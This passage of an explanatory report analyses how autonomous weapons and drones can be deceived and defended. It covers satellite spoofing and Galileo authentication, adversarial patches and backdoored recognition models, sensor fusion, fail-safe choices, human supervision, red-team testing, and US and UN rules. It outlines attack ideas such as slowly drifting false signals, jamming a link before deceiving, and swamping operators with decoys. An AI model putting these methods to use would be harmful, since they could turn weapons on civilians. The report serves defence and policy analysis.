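Kwik's test is mainly meant to guide an adversary who wants to obey the law and asks beforehand whether a deception is an attack. A group planning a massacre won't ask, and it may choose the busiest market day. A deployer who knows such a group is active nearby has to plan for that, and a feasible precaution might be to switch the gun off whenever the market is open.

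## Which safeguards can be built into the weapon?

Engineers can make most of these deceptions harder, usually by giving the weapon a second source to check its sensor readings against. This check fails if the same deception affects both. Designers must also decide what the weapon does with its explosive after it detects a false reading. In June 2026, a Ukrainian naval drone that had lost contact with its operators blew up in a Romanian port.

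### Satellite signals with proof of origin

Signal authentication counters the counterfeit satellite signals that could send a drone to the wrong place. Europe's Galileo was the first satellite system to offer it to civilian users worldwide. The free service has been operational since July 2025, according to *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, a page from the EU's space agency, EUSPA.

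*First Galileo SAS Authenticated Time Solution* (Galan-Figueras, Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) explains how Galileo receivers can check that navigation data is authentic. The satellite broadcasts the data with a short tag, which the system calculates from the data and a secret key. The system publishes the key only afterwards. The receiver then repeats the calculation, and if the result matches the tag, the data came from someone who had the key before it was public. A forger can't make up a key, because a one-way calculation links each new key to one the receiver already trusts.

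The tag proves who wrote the message, but the receiver computes distances from the signal's arrival time. If an adversary rebroadcasts a genuine signal, its tags could still be valid even though the delay makes the distance wrong. EUSPA says the unpredictable tags make replay more difficult. Galan-Figueras and colleagues agree that they help, but point out that only brief parts of the signal are unpredictable.

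Galileo is therefore adding a service that also protects the arrival times, by encrypting the part of the signal that receivers use to measure distance. So far only two satellites transmit it. They are on opposite sides of the same orbit, so a receiver can have at most one in view, but it needs four to work out its position. In the summer of 2026, the researchers recorded the signal near Leuven in Belgium with an antenna whose position they already knew, and worked out the time from it. They believe this was the first time anyone had done so with an authenticated civilian signal.

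The check takes at least 10 seconds, with 30 seconds between checks. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 1.5 km in those 30 seconds. The check is acceptable on a long route but too slow for the final dive.

Authentication also does not prevent jamming, as EUSPA's *GALILEO OPEN SERVICE NAVIGATION MESSAGE AUTHENTICATION (OSNMA) Info Note* acknowledges. A drone that rejects a false signal is no better off than one that has lost the signal, though that is still better than following a false route. Authentication wouldn't have protected the power station at Auvere if jamming alone sent the drone there. The main cost is a receiver that supports the service. Inside GNSS, a trade publication, reported that the focus had shifted to adoption by early 2026.

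Receivers can also look for signs of spoofing, such as a sudden jump in signal strength. A receiver with several antennas can estimate each signal's direction. Genuine signals arrive from all over the sky, while those from a single spoofer arrive from one direction. But Galan-Figueras and colleagues warn that such checks can't always identify a subtle spoofer. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) considers interference-blocking antenna arrays too large, heavy and power-hungry for small drones.

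### Comparing position with motion and landscape

Comparing satellite and inertial positions, as described earlier, can miss a small error because the software has to allow for drift in the drone's own instruments. With a heading error of 3 degrees, the inertial estimate is off by about 5 km after 100 km of flight. If the software allows for that much drift, it can't reject a false position 5 km away.

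A spoofer could exploit this tolerance by changing the false signal slowly. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) cites published work on signals that avoid such checks this way. Better instruments drift less, so the software can use a tighter tolerance, but they cost more. The 2026 drone security survey lists a combined satellite and inertial check for low-cost autopilots as future research.

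Over long distances, a camera or terrain sensor is a more useful check on the satellite position, because each landmark it recognises corrects the accumulated drift. Wilson and Donnelly, in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, give the example of the KUB-10M, a Russian loitering munition with a range of 100 km that uses optical guidance instead of GPS. A camera and a satellite receiver are unlikely to be wrong in the same way, but the check may fail over snow or unbroken forest.

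### Agreement between different sensors

A weapon can also check its target with several kinds of sensor. Zhang and colleagues expect that a printed pattern that fools a camera would not fool a radar, and they recommend combining the two. The history of sea mines suggests that combining sensors could also protect a fuze from early detonation. The extra sensor adds weight and cost, and the weapon will fail to attack some real targets because one sensor does not detect them.

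If a false satellite signal shifts the calculated position of every drone in a swarm by the same 5 km, the distances between the drones remain correct, so comparing those distances won't reveal the attack. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) addresses this by using parallax, the differences in what the drones receive that arise when the transmitter is nearby instead of in orbit.

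A single decoy can also fool different types of sensor. A fake tank with a metal skin and a heater might fool a camera, a radar and a heat sensor at once. The patterned bag wouldn't fool a radar, but the radar still might not reveal the camera's mistake.

How the software combines the readings matters as much as the number of sensors. Wilson and Donnelly describe drones that merge camera, heat, sound and radar data into one score and lock on when that score passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 75%, the camera's score is 98% and the radar's is 60%. The average is 79%, so the drone attacks, even though the radar's score is below the threshold. If each sensor had to reach 75% separately, the drone would not attack.

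A majority vote among sensors isn't reliable either. Zhang and colleagues examine the self-driving Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Two of the car's three sensor systems (camera, radar and laser) failed to identify her correctly, so a vote would have produced the wrong answer.

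After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. American accident investigators reported that this would have prevented the collision. A weapon could use the same method, and treat an object that switches between "rifle" and "bag" as uncertain instead of acting on the latest label. The crash involved no adversary, so it shows only that several sensors can fail together in ordinary conditions.

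An adversary can also exploit the fallback rule, which determines what the weapon relies on when a sensor fails. If a drone switches from camera to satellite navigation whenever its view is blocked, an adversary could use smoke to make it rely on a falsified satellite signal. A safer rule would require the satellite position to pass the same checks as before, or stop the drone from attacking until the camera recovers. The drawback is that ordinary fog could also keep the drone from attacking.

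### Models that resist misleading patterns

If only the camera can tell a bag from a rifle, the gun depends on its image-recognition model. Developers can harden the model through adversarial training, in which they create patterns that fool it, add them to the training pictures with the correct labels, and train it again. This worked on RAND's radar model, but a model trained on known patterns may still be vulnerable to new ones.

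Other software tries to find a suspicious pattern and remove its effect before the model labels the picture. One such defence, mentioned earlier, tended to mistake people for patches. That could be deadly on a weapon that holds fire when civilians are near its target, because the weapon could fire if the software removed those civilians from the picture.

Zhang and colleagues tested two further defences on their simple image-recognition network, and both had serious drawbacks. Shuffling the pixels in a secret way made attacks much less effective but reduced the network's accuracy on ordinary images by 20%. They also considered keeping several models in reserve, so that the deployer could replace one that an adversary had stolen, but dividing the training data among the models made each one weaker. Under an attack by someone with no inside knowledge, three such models were right only 10% to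 12% of the time, compared with 18% for one model trained on all the data.

They also recommend analysing each picture at several sizes, since a pattern that works at one size is unlikely to work at all of them. They wanted to find hidden vehicles, so a detection at any size was useful. A gun would instead need to fire only if the model detected a rifle at every size. If a detection at any size were enough, each additional size would give a false rifle another chance to be mistaken for a real one.

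A certified model has a mathematical guarantee that no pattern up to a certain size can change its answer for a particular picture. PatchCleanser, published by Princeton University researchers in 2022, provides this guarantee by covering parts of the picture with masks. The masks are large enough, and close enough together, that at least one hides the whole pattern wherever it is. If the model gives the right label with every possible pair of masks, the researchers can prove that no pattern of that size will mislead the method.

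On a standard set of photographs with 1,000 labels, PatchCleanser correctly labelled 83.9% of unaltered pictures. It could guarantee the right label for only 62.1%, and only against a square pattern covering up to 2% of the picture. A bag close to the camera could easily cover more. The guarantee also applied to labelling a whole picture, not to finding every object in a street. The model has to examine each picture dozens of times, which is difficult for a gun's computer that receives 30 pictures a second. No manufacturer is known to have published such a guarantee for a weapon.

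### Protecting the training data and software

Hardening a model against patterns won't necessarily remove a backdoor. To counter poisoning, developers can record where each training picture came from, limit who can change it, and have different people check the labels. They can also train a second model without the data they trust least and investigate where the two disagree. This takes time and leaves less data to train on, which is a problem when pictures of military vehicles are already scarce.

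Secrecy adds only a little protection against misleading patterns, as RAND's picture test showed. The full results include adversaries with partial knowledge:

| What the adversary knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything about the network | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

A deployer should also expect the adversary to capture some weapons. Ukrainian specialists were able to read the software of the drones from Zaporizhzhia, and encryption would make this harder. The 2026 drone security survey describes hardware that gives each drone an identity nobody can copy, so that an adversary who captures one can't use its credentials to impersonate it.

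Signed software counters tampering after development. The weapon's computer checks a digital signature and refuses to run any program or model that the manufacturer hasn't approved. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) describes what can happen without this check. In 2015, hackers remotely broke into a Jeep Cherokee while someone was driving it. They could alter the software on one of its chips and send commands to the steering and brakes, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. But a signature shows only who approved the software, so a model that someone poisoned before approval would still pass.

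The command link needs similar protection. According to the 2026 survey, MAVLink, a widely used language for communication between drones and their ground stations, sends messages unencrypted. Its newer version lets operators sign commands, but few do. Encryption uses more power and can delay commands, but without protection an adversary could forge the command that tells a drone to abort or return.

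### Limits that no sensor reading can override

The most dependable limits are physical. A metal stop can prevent a gun from turning toward a market, whatever its software detects. A gun loaded with 20 rounds can't fire a 21st. If a drone flies at 100 km/h and carries fuel for half an hour, it can't go more than

100 km/h × 0.5 h = 50 km

in still air, even if every position it computes is false.

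These limits protect civilians from every kind of deception, including unforeseen ones. They also restrict the weapon when nobody is deceiving it. Attackers can approach through the sector that the gun can't cover, and a drone with little fuel can't reach a distant target. The Ukrainian drones that flew up to 1,000 km could not have had a tight fuel limit.

A timer gives similar protection if it uses the weapon's own clock, since a clock that corrects itself by satellite could be spoofed. But a timer limits only how long the weapon operates, not where it is when the time runs out.

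A programmed boundary is weaker because it works only if the drone's estimate of its position is accurate. The software could add a safety margin that grows the longer the drone flies without a reliable position. But a margin wide enough to protect the power station at Auvere would also have ruled out an attack on the nearby port of Ust-Luga. The deployer would have to give up such targets or equip the drone with a better way to navigate.

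Limits on the type of target also depend on sensors, so they work best when civilians can't easily resemble the target. An anti-drone gun that fires only at fast objects well above the ground is unlikely to mistake a villager for a target. An adversary could still create a false radar track in the sky, so the gun also needs a physical limit on where its rounds can go.

### What should a weapon do when it is in doubt?

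If a munition destroys itself whenever its sensor readings disagree, an adversary can set it off by making them disagree, which is easier than imitating a target convincingly. If the munition continues its attack despite the disagreement, it may hit civilians.

The explosion in the Romanian port of Constanța involved both problems. On the afternoon of 4 June 2026, Ukrainian forces lost contact with four naval drones near Sevastopol, about 250 km from the Romanian coast. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic warfare, according to *MApN* (2026) from the Romanian news agency Agerpres.

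At about 5:50 the next morning, one of the drones was stuck at a berth near the headquarters of Romania's maritime rescue agency. The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Blames Jamming as Drone Strays into Romanian Port and Explodes* (2026) says Romanian specialists were examining it and hoping to deactivate it. At around 10:00, Ukraine warned Romania that the drone would soon explode. The warning gave the teams 10 to 15 minutes to withdraw, according to the Romanian defence minister, Radu Miruță, quoted in Mediafax's *Radu Miruță, după incidentul din Portul Constanța*. The drone blew up at about 10:30 without hurting anyone, according to PBS's *No one hurt in maritime drone explosion* (2026).

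Miruță said that Ukraine had also given the times at which all four drones were programmed to explode. Two exploded about 145 km east of Constanța and another somewhat closer. If that is right, the timers worked as intended, but one drone was in a civilian port when its timer ran out.

The drone's engine was probably still running for much of the way to Romania, although Ukraine said that the drone had drifted there. Even if it lost contact at noon, it covered about 250 km in under 18 hours, an average of at least 14 km/h, which is much faster than sea currents normally carry a vessel. If it had stopped when it lost contact, it would probably have exploded far out at sea. But if these drones were built to stop when they lost contact, Russia could have stopped any of them just by jamming its link.

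Miruță proposed that Ukraine program its drones to explode before they enter Romanian waters. Kyiv Independent's *Romania wants Ukrainian naval drones to self-detonate when nearing its territorial waters* places the detonation point 12 nautical miles outside those waters, but the fuller interview in HotNews.ro's *Ce căuta drona ucraineană în apele României* places it 12 nautical miles from the shore, which is the outer limit of those waters. The rule would be in the drone's software from launch, so nobody would need to send a command.

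This would work only if the drone could determine its own position. Miruță had asked Ukraine whether it still knew the drones' positions after losing contact with them. The rule could also let an adversary set off the drone. If the drone relied on open satellite signals, the adversary could send false ones that made it compute a position inside Romanian waters, and it would explode wherever it really was, perhaps beside a merchant ship. Nobody has reported such an attack.

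Having a drone destroy itself at a border isn't obviously safer for people on land either. If all 39 drones that strayed into Estonia had done so on entry, there could have been 39 explosions, although some would have been over water, since Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) mentions crossings over Lake Peipus and the Gulf of Narva. Most of the drones left Estonia without harming anyone, though that was partly luck, and people had little time to react to the ones that came down. Latvian radar detected the drone that exploded in Krāslava only about ten minutes before impact, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026).

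The best response depends on what is below:

| Response | Over a town | Over open ground | Over its own troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction | Fragments and burning fuel may hit people | Usually harmless, and leaves little to capture | May kill the troops |
| Disarming | The falling drone can still kill, and explosive remains in the street | Little immediate danger, but the adversary may recover the drone | Much safer than an explosion, and the troops can recover the drone |
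| Returning | Removes the danger if navigation works | Saves the drone if navigation works | Puts a possibly armed drone above them |
| Landing | Rarely enough clear space | Best chance of a safe landing, but also of capture | Safe if the drone disarms and the troops expect it |

Choosing the response by location would again require a trustworthy position. Disarming is therefore probably the best default when the weapon doesn't know what is below it. A 100 kg drone that hits the ground at 50 metres a second has an energy of

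½ × 100 kg × (50 m/s)² = 125 kJ,

about as much as 30 grams of TNT releases. A 20 kg warhead would release over 600 times as much. The falling drone could still kill the person it hit, but it would be much less likely to kill everyone nearby. An adversary who caused the doubt would have stopped the attack without being able to choose where the warhead exploded.

The deployer loses the drone, however, and the adversary may reuse its explosive or study its software. Unexploded munitions also endanger people who find them later. A 1996 treaty on landmines deals with a similar problem by requiring two mechanisms in anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. At least 90% of the mines must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup, such as a battery that runs down, must leave no more than one in a thousand working after 120 days. A drone could use a similar backup to disable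 its fuze permanently, though the explosive would still need clearing.

A drone that returns or lands as a fallback may rely on a sensor that is being spoofed. If the Iranian account of the RQ-170's capture is true, the drone's fallback rule made the capture possible. A drone that has lost its link should therefore not navigate home by satellite signals it can't verify.

When spoofing is suspected, the safe response for an automated gun is usually to stop firing, since it has no warhead that might fall on someone. But an adversary could deliberately raise that suspicion just before an assault to keep the gun from firing. That risk might be acceptable at a base where soldiers could take over, but it might not be on a ship with an incoming missile a few seconds away, so the same rule can't suit every gun.

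### Matching the safeguards to the attacks

| Safeguard | Early detonation | Drone sent to the wrong place | Gun fires on civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated satellite signals | No effect on a proximity fuze | Reject forged data, but don't stop jamming | No effect on a fixed gun |
| Comparison with motion or landscape | No effect on a proximity fuze | Catches large errors; a camera also limits slow ones | No effect on a fixed gun |
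| Agreement between sensors | Helps if the fuze measures distance in two different ways | Helps a lost drone reject a wrong target | Helps if a second sensor can tell a bag from a rifle |
| Hardened model | No effect on a radio fuze | May stop an attack on a lookalike target | Makes known patterns less effective |
| Protected data and software | Prevents changes to a software-controlled fuze | Prevents changes to routes and target lists | Makes backdoors harder to insert |
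| Fixed limits | Later arming shortens the exposed part of the flight | Limited fuel restricts how far it can stray | Physical stops keep the gun from pointing at civilians |
| Disarming or ceasing fire when in doubt | Prevents the explosion if the fuze detects the deception in time | Reduces the harm where the drone falls | Prevents the shot, but lets an adversary silence the gun |

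## Can human supervision, testing and rules catch what the weapon misses?

A person can stop a deceived weapon from attacking civilians, but only if they have enough time, a working link to the weapon and a view of the scene that the deception hasn't distorted. Adversarial tests can find some weaknesses before the weapon is used. American policy lists spoofing among the causes of failure that designers and testers must deal with. The international text that states agreed in September 2026 seems to cover spoofing only indirectly, and in November states left open whether any future rules will be binding.

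### Why a person might not be fooled

Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) argue in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* that people can act as a fail-safe for autonomous weapons. The title refers to an experiment in which slight changes to a picture made software label a school bus as an ostrich, a mistake no soldier would make. If an operator has to approve each attack, the adversary has to fool both a neural network and a person, and a pattern that fools the network usually doesn't fool the person.

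The argument for human supervision depends on people and machines making different mistakes, just as a second sensor is useful because its mistakes differ from the first's. An operator also knows things that the gun doesn't measure. For example, if the gun detects forty people with rifles in a vegetable queue on market day, an operator who knows about the market can recognize that the detection is probably wrong.

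A human operator can't catch every deception. A good decoy fools people too, and an operator watching a drone's video may not notice that the forest below is in the wrong country. Amoroso and colleagues also accept that an adversary can attack software that only advises an operator. They describe a test of a model that explains its own labels. After researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck, the model still labelled it a truck, but its explanation pointed only to the cloudy sky. An operator who used such explanations to check labels would learn nothing about the truck.

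Amoroso and colleagues seem too generous when they call purely defensive weapons aimed at objects, such as the Phalanx gun, unproblematic. They argue that these weapons protect people by reacting faster than anyone could, but the Phalanx on the USS Jarrett hit the USS Missouri while firing at a cloud of chaff.

### Time, trust and a cut link

Supervision can mean that an operator has to approve each attack, or that the weapon attacks unless the operator vetoes it. If jamming cuts the link to the operator, a weapon that needs approval holds its fire, but one that only allows a veto keeps attacking and nobody can stop it. An adversary could therefore jam the link first and then deceive the weapon.

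Jamming can weaken human supervision even without spoofing. A weapon that needs human approval to fire will hold fire whenever the enemy jams it, so the army using it will want to drop the requirement. Something like this has happened in Ukraine, where jamming led both sides to let software finish an attack, and where the latest Russian V2Us have no modem at all.

Time is often short. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers its last kilometre in 20 seconds. If an operator needs 15 seconds to look at a picture and decide, there is time for one check. An adversary can also use up the operator's attention with false targets. At 15 seconds each, one operator can check

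3,600 ÷ 15 = 240 detections an hour.

If decoys make the guns report 600, the operator can't check 360 of them, so the army has to decide in advance whether the guns fire or hold fire in those cases.

Operators may also trust the machine too much. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave volunteers a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right. A weapon's accuracy in ordinary use may make this worse. The gun in the earlier calculation wrongly selected one person every 200 days, so an operator could easily finish a six-month tour without seeing a mistake, and the next operator might then see ten in a day.

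People can also make mistakes when the machine's data is correct. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's system had recorded the airliner climbing, although crew members reported that it was descending toward them.

For now, supervision is the norm. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the organisation reissued in March 2026, operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. Armies also use most of them only where there are no civilians. (Mines, which the ICRC counts as simple autonomous weapons, are an exception.)

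The US military may be moving from having humans approve AI actions toward having humans monitor them. An April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

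### What the Patriot crews saw and did

People supervised the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003. The official findings explain why that wasn't enough.

In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radar missile coming straight at them. The system had classified the Tornado as one because its flight path met the criteria, which were broad enough to cover anti-radar missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq might have had. The crew sent an electronic query for a friendly identification code and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

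The crew did roughly what the Army had taught them. The inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and that their training had concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had poor information about what else was in the air. The inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when it changed course if the crew had waited, but waiting might have killed them if the missile had been real.

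According to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), supervisors were keeping the battery's launchers on standby before the second shootdown as a precaution because of the first incident. When a false ballistic missile track appeared, a commander ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, but not to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so the order unintentionally caused it to fire as soon as the launchers were ready. Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of the F/A-18, was killed.

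In January 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance. It found that operating the system largely automatically suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, in which friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered enemy missiles. The board also criticised the identification equipment and the communications between units, and recommended giving operators more control.

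The incidents only partly test the fail-safe argument, because the crews never had a picture of the aircraft. They had a symbol from the system that had made the mistake. An operator who can see a villager with a bag through a camera is in a much better position to catch such a mistake.

### Testing a weapon against a deceiver

A test team that plays the adversary, often called a red team, tries to make the weapon attack the wrong target or miss its intended one, and reports what worked.

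The result depends on how much the team knows about the weapon. A team with a copy of the weapon's model can look for the worst case, while one that can only observe the weapon from outside is closer to a militia's position. RAND found little difference between the two in its picture test, and armies lose weapons to capture, so it makes sense to start with a team that has full knowledge.

The team then has to test its tricks outdoors, because the RAND and Woo and Lee tests showed that computer results can be a poor guide to what happens there. Developers can expose navigation receivers to real interference at test ranges. The US Air Force runs such trials at White Sands, and Norwegian authorities run an event called Jammertest on the island of Andøya.

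Testers should include the operator too, preferably without revealing which runs contain a deception, because an operator who expects a trick will look harder than one who is hours into a quiet shift.

Even a thorough test leaves doubt. Suppose that a team tries 30 deceptions, chosen at random from all those that an adversary might use, and none of them works. The testers can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of the possible deceptions would work. If the true share were 10%, an adversary who tried 20 would have a

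1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

chance of finding at least one that did. And testers don't really choose at random. They try what they know about, while the adversary looks for something that they don't.

The result also applies only to the version of the software that the team attacked, so testers need to repeat their old attacks on each new version and add new attacks. If a full test takes 30 days and the army needs a new version every 20, some versions will reach soldiers only partly tested. Holding them back also carries a risk, because the old version may have a weakness that the adversary is already exploiting.

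American testers were not well prepared for this in 2023. In *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force*, the US National Academies found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI systems. They recommended putting a senior leader in charge of AI testing and doing more research on how adversaries could attack such systems. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had been working on defences against deception since 2019. In 2025 it began SABER, a programme to build a red team for battlefield AI.

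### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. They are meant to make failures that lead to unintended engagements less likely and less harmful. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target.

The directive treats deception as a cause of failure. The Federation of American Scientists quotes part of the list of causes in the first version, from 2012, including degraded communications and enemy cyber attacks. The list also names jamming, spoofing and decoys.

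Under the 2023 version, testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. A weapon that can't complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended must stop or get input from an operator. Designers must protect weapons from unauthorised interference, with stronger protection where interference could do more harm. After a software change, testers must check that the safety features still work and test any new operating state the change created.

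Senior officials also have to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, such as the Phalanx gun, are exempt. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. It doesn't require a person to approve every attack.

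The directive covers manipulation fairly well on paper. But it doesn't set a pass mark, such as the share of hostile tests a weapon must survive, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy.

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One of the memorandum's aims, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but there is no public sign of a finished update, so the 2023 version appears to remain in force.

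### American testing in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office that oversees operational testing, leaving it with 46 people, about half its previous staff.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which include verification and real-time monitoring. Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

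Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage. The sample of ten is small and includes surveillance and decision tools as well as targeting software. The survey still matters for spoofing because an adversary may find a new trick only after deployment, when monitoring is the main way to notice it. The division that helps teach the principles was allowed to hire ten people but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

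Meanwhile, the Pentagon is trying to field weapons faster. Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone systems on 28 September. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it bars the armed services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders must also weigh the risk of delay, which is reasonable when drones are already attacking a base. But an unchanged system can become less safe when the enemy learns a new trick, and it isn't clear whether that would count as a material change.

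Two days later, Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare. Its tasks include a buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Frequent rapid tests could find weaknesses sooner than one big trial every few years, but only if they include a red team.

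### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States and Türkiye haven't joined the treaty, though the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Only a minority of states are known to carry out such reviews systematically.

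Lawyers reviewing an autonomous weapon would ask, among other things, whether a commander can direct it at a specific military target. They need test results to answer that, so their review can't be much better than the testing behind it. If the testers didn't try to deceive the weapon, the lawyers will be judging only how it behaves without interference.

Reviewers may also disagree about whether deception is their concern. The usual view is that a review covers a weapon's normal, expected use, not every conceivable misuse. A reviewer could therefore leave out an adversary's deception because it isn't the deployer's use of the weapon. That would be hard to defend for a drone that will fly through heavy jamming and spoofing every day, since interference is part of its normal use.

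The review may need to be repeated after a software update. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft discussed by states in the UN group of experts on autonomous weapons, recommends reviewing any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. Retraining the recognition model would presumably qualify. In the United States, under Hegseth's September memo, lawyers are expected to finish reviewing an anti-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. That may be enough time to read a good test report, but not to do the testing if the report is missing.

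### The treaty talks of 2026

The group of experts works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts landmines and bans blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block them.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The report contains elements for a possible future instrument and is not binding. According to a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the French delegate reminded the others during the talks that the text was not a treaty. Türkiye stated that the text created no new obligations and shouldn't lead to a binding instrument, according to a later United Nations transcript. In the same session, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on what its designers built it for. A gun with an automatic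 mode would therefore count even if soldiers usually fire it themselves.

The table compares how the successive texts deal with manipulation.

| Text | Direct reference to manipulation | Provisions that could help indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles, 2019 | Developers should consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing | Developers should also consider the risk that terrorist groups acquire the weapons |
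| Draft, December 2025 | None | Realistic simulations, review of major changes, measures against undue trust in machines, a way to deactivate the weapon |
| Draft, July 2026 | None in the ICRC's summary | Testing in realistic and variable conditions; adequate predictability and reliability |
| Final report, September 2026 | None in the chair's or Human Rights Watch's summary | Human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk throughout the weapon's life |
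| Conference decision, November 2026 | None reported | Two more years to develop an instrument |

The July draft's reliability requirement was probably the most useful of these provisions. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called it essential to meaningful human control. The requirement didn't mention deception, but states could have read it that broadly, since a gun that fails because someone walks past with a bag it misidentifies is hardly reliable.

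The final version dropped the references to predictability, reliability, design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which attributes the weakening to Russia, the United States and others. A transcript from preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* also shows Austria complaining that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

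That conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. Nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, The News International reports in *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The compromise gives the group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the compromise a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN resolution in October.

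### Binding limits or existing law

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It wants other autonomous weapons to be used only where civilians are absent, under effective human supervision, and with limits on targets, area and time.

The ban on targeting people would do the most to prevent the market scenario. If a gun has no target profile for people, a patterned bag has nothing to match. An adversary could still try to make a bus look like a tank to a weapon that targets tanks, but a bus is harder to disguise than a bag, and few buses would be nearby if armies kept such weapons away from civilians.

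A ban on unpredictable weapons would be harder to apply because, as Amoroso and colleagues point out, an attack can suddenly make a predictable system unpredictable. If the ban covered every weapon that some conceivable trick could make unpredictable, it would cover nearly all weapons that recognise images. Judging weapons only by how they behave without an adversary would leave out spoofing. A ban based on foreseeable deceptions would be more workable, though states would argue about which deceptions were foreseeable.

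Russia told the preparatory meeting for the conference that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. In its view, existing law applies in full, states should choose their own forms of human control, and autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians. The United States also argues that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

There is something to this. Existing law already forbids weapons that a commander can't direct at a specific military target, and it requires attackers to take precautions. A treaty wouldn't deter a militia that is planning a massacre, and it wouldn't bind states that stayed out. A rule that required human approval for every shot could cost lives on a ship with seconds to stop a missile. (The ICRC's proposal would still allow guns that defend ships against missiles.)

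But existing law doesn't specify how well a weapon must withstand deception, and it mostly leaves states to judge their own tests. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) calls for the draft's recommendations on testing and review to become legal obligations. This would help only if the obligations included tests against deliberate deception, and a state could still run those tests badly. The case for a ban is stronger for guns that fire on people, because a state without such guns doesn't need to test them against every bag that might fool them.

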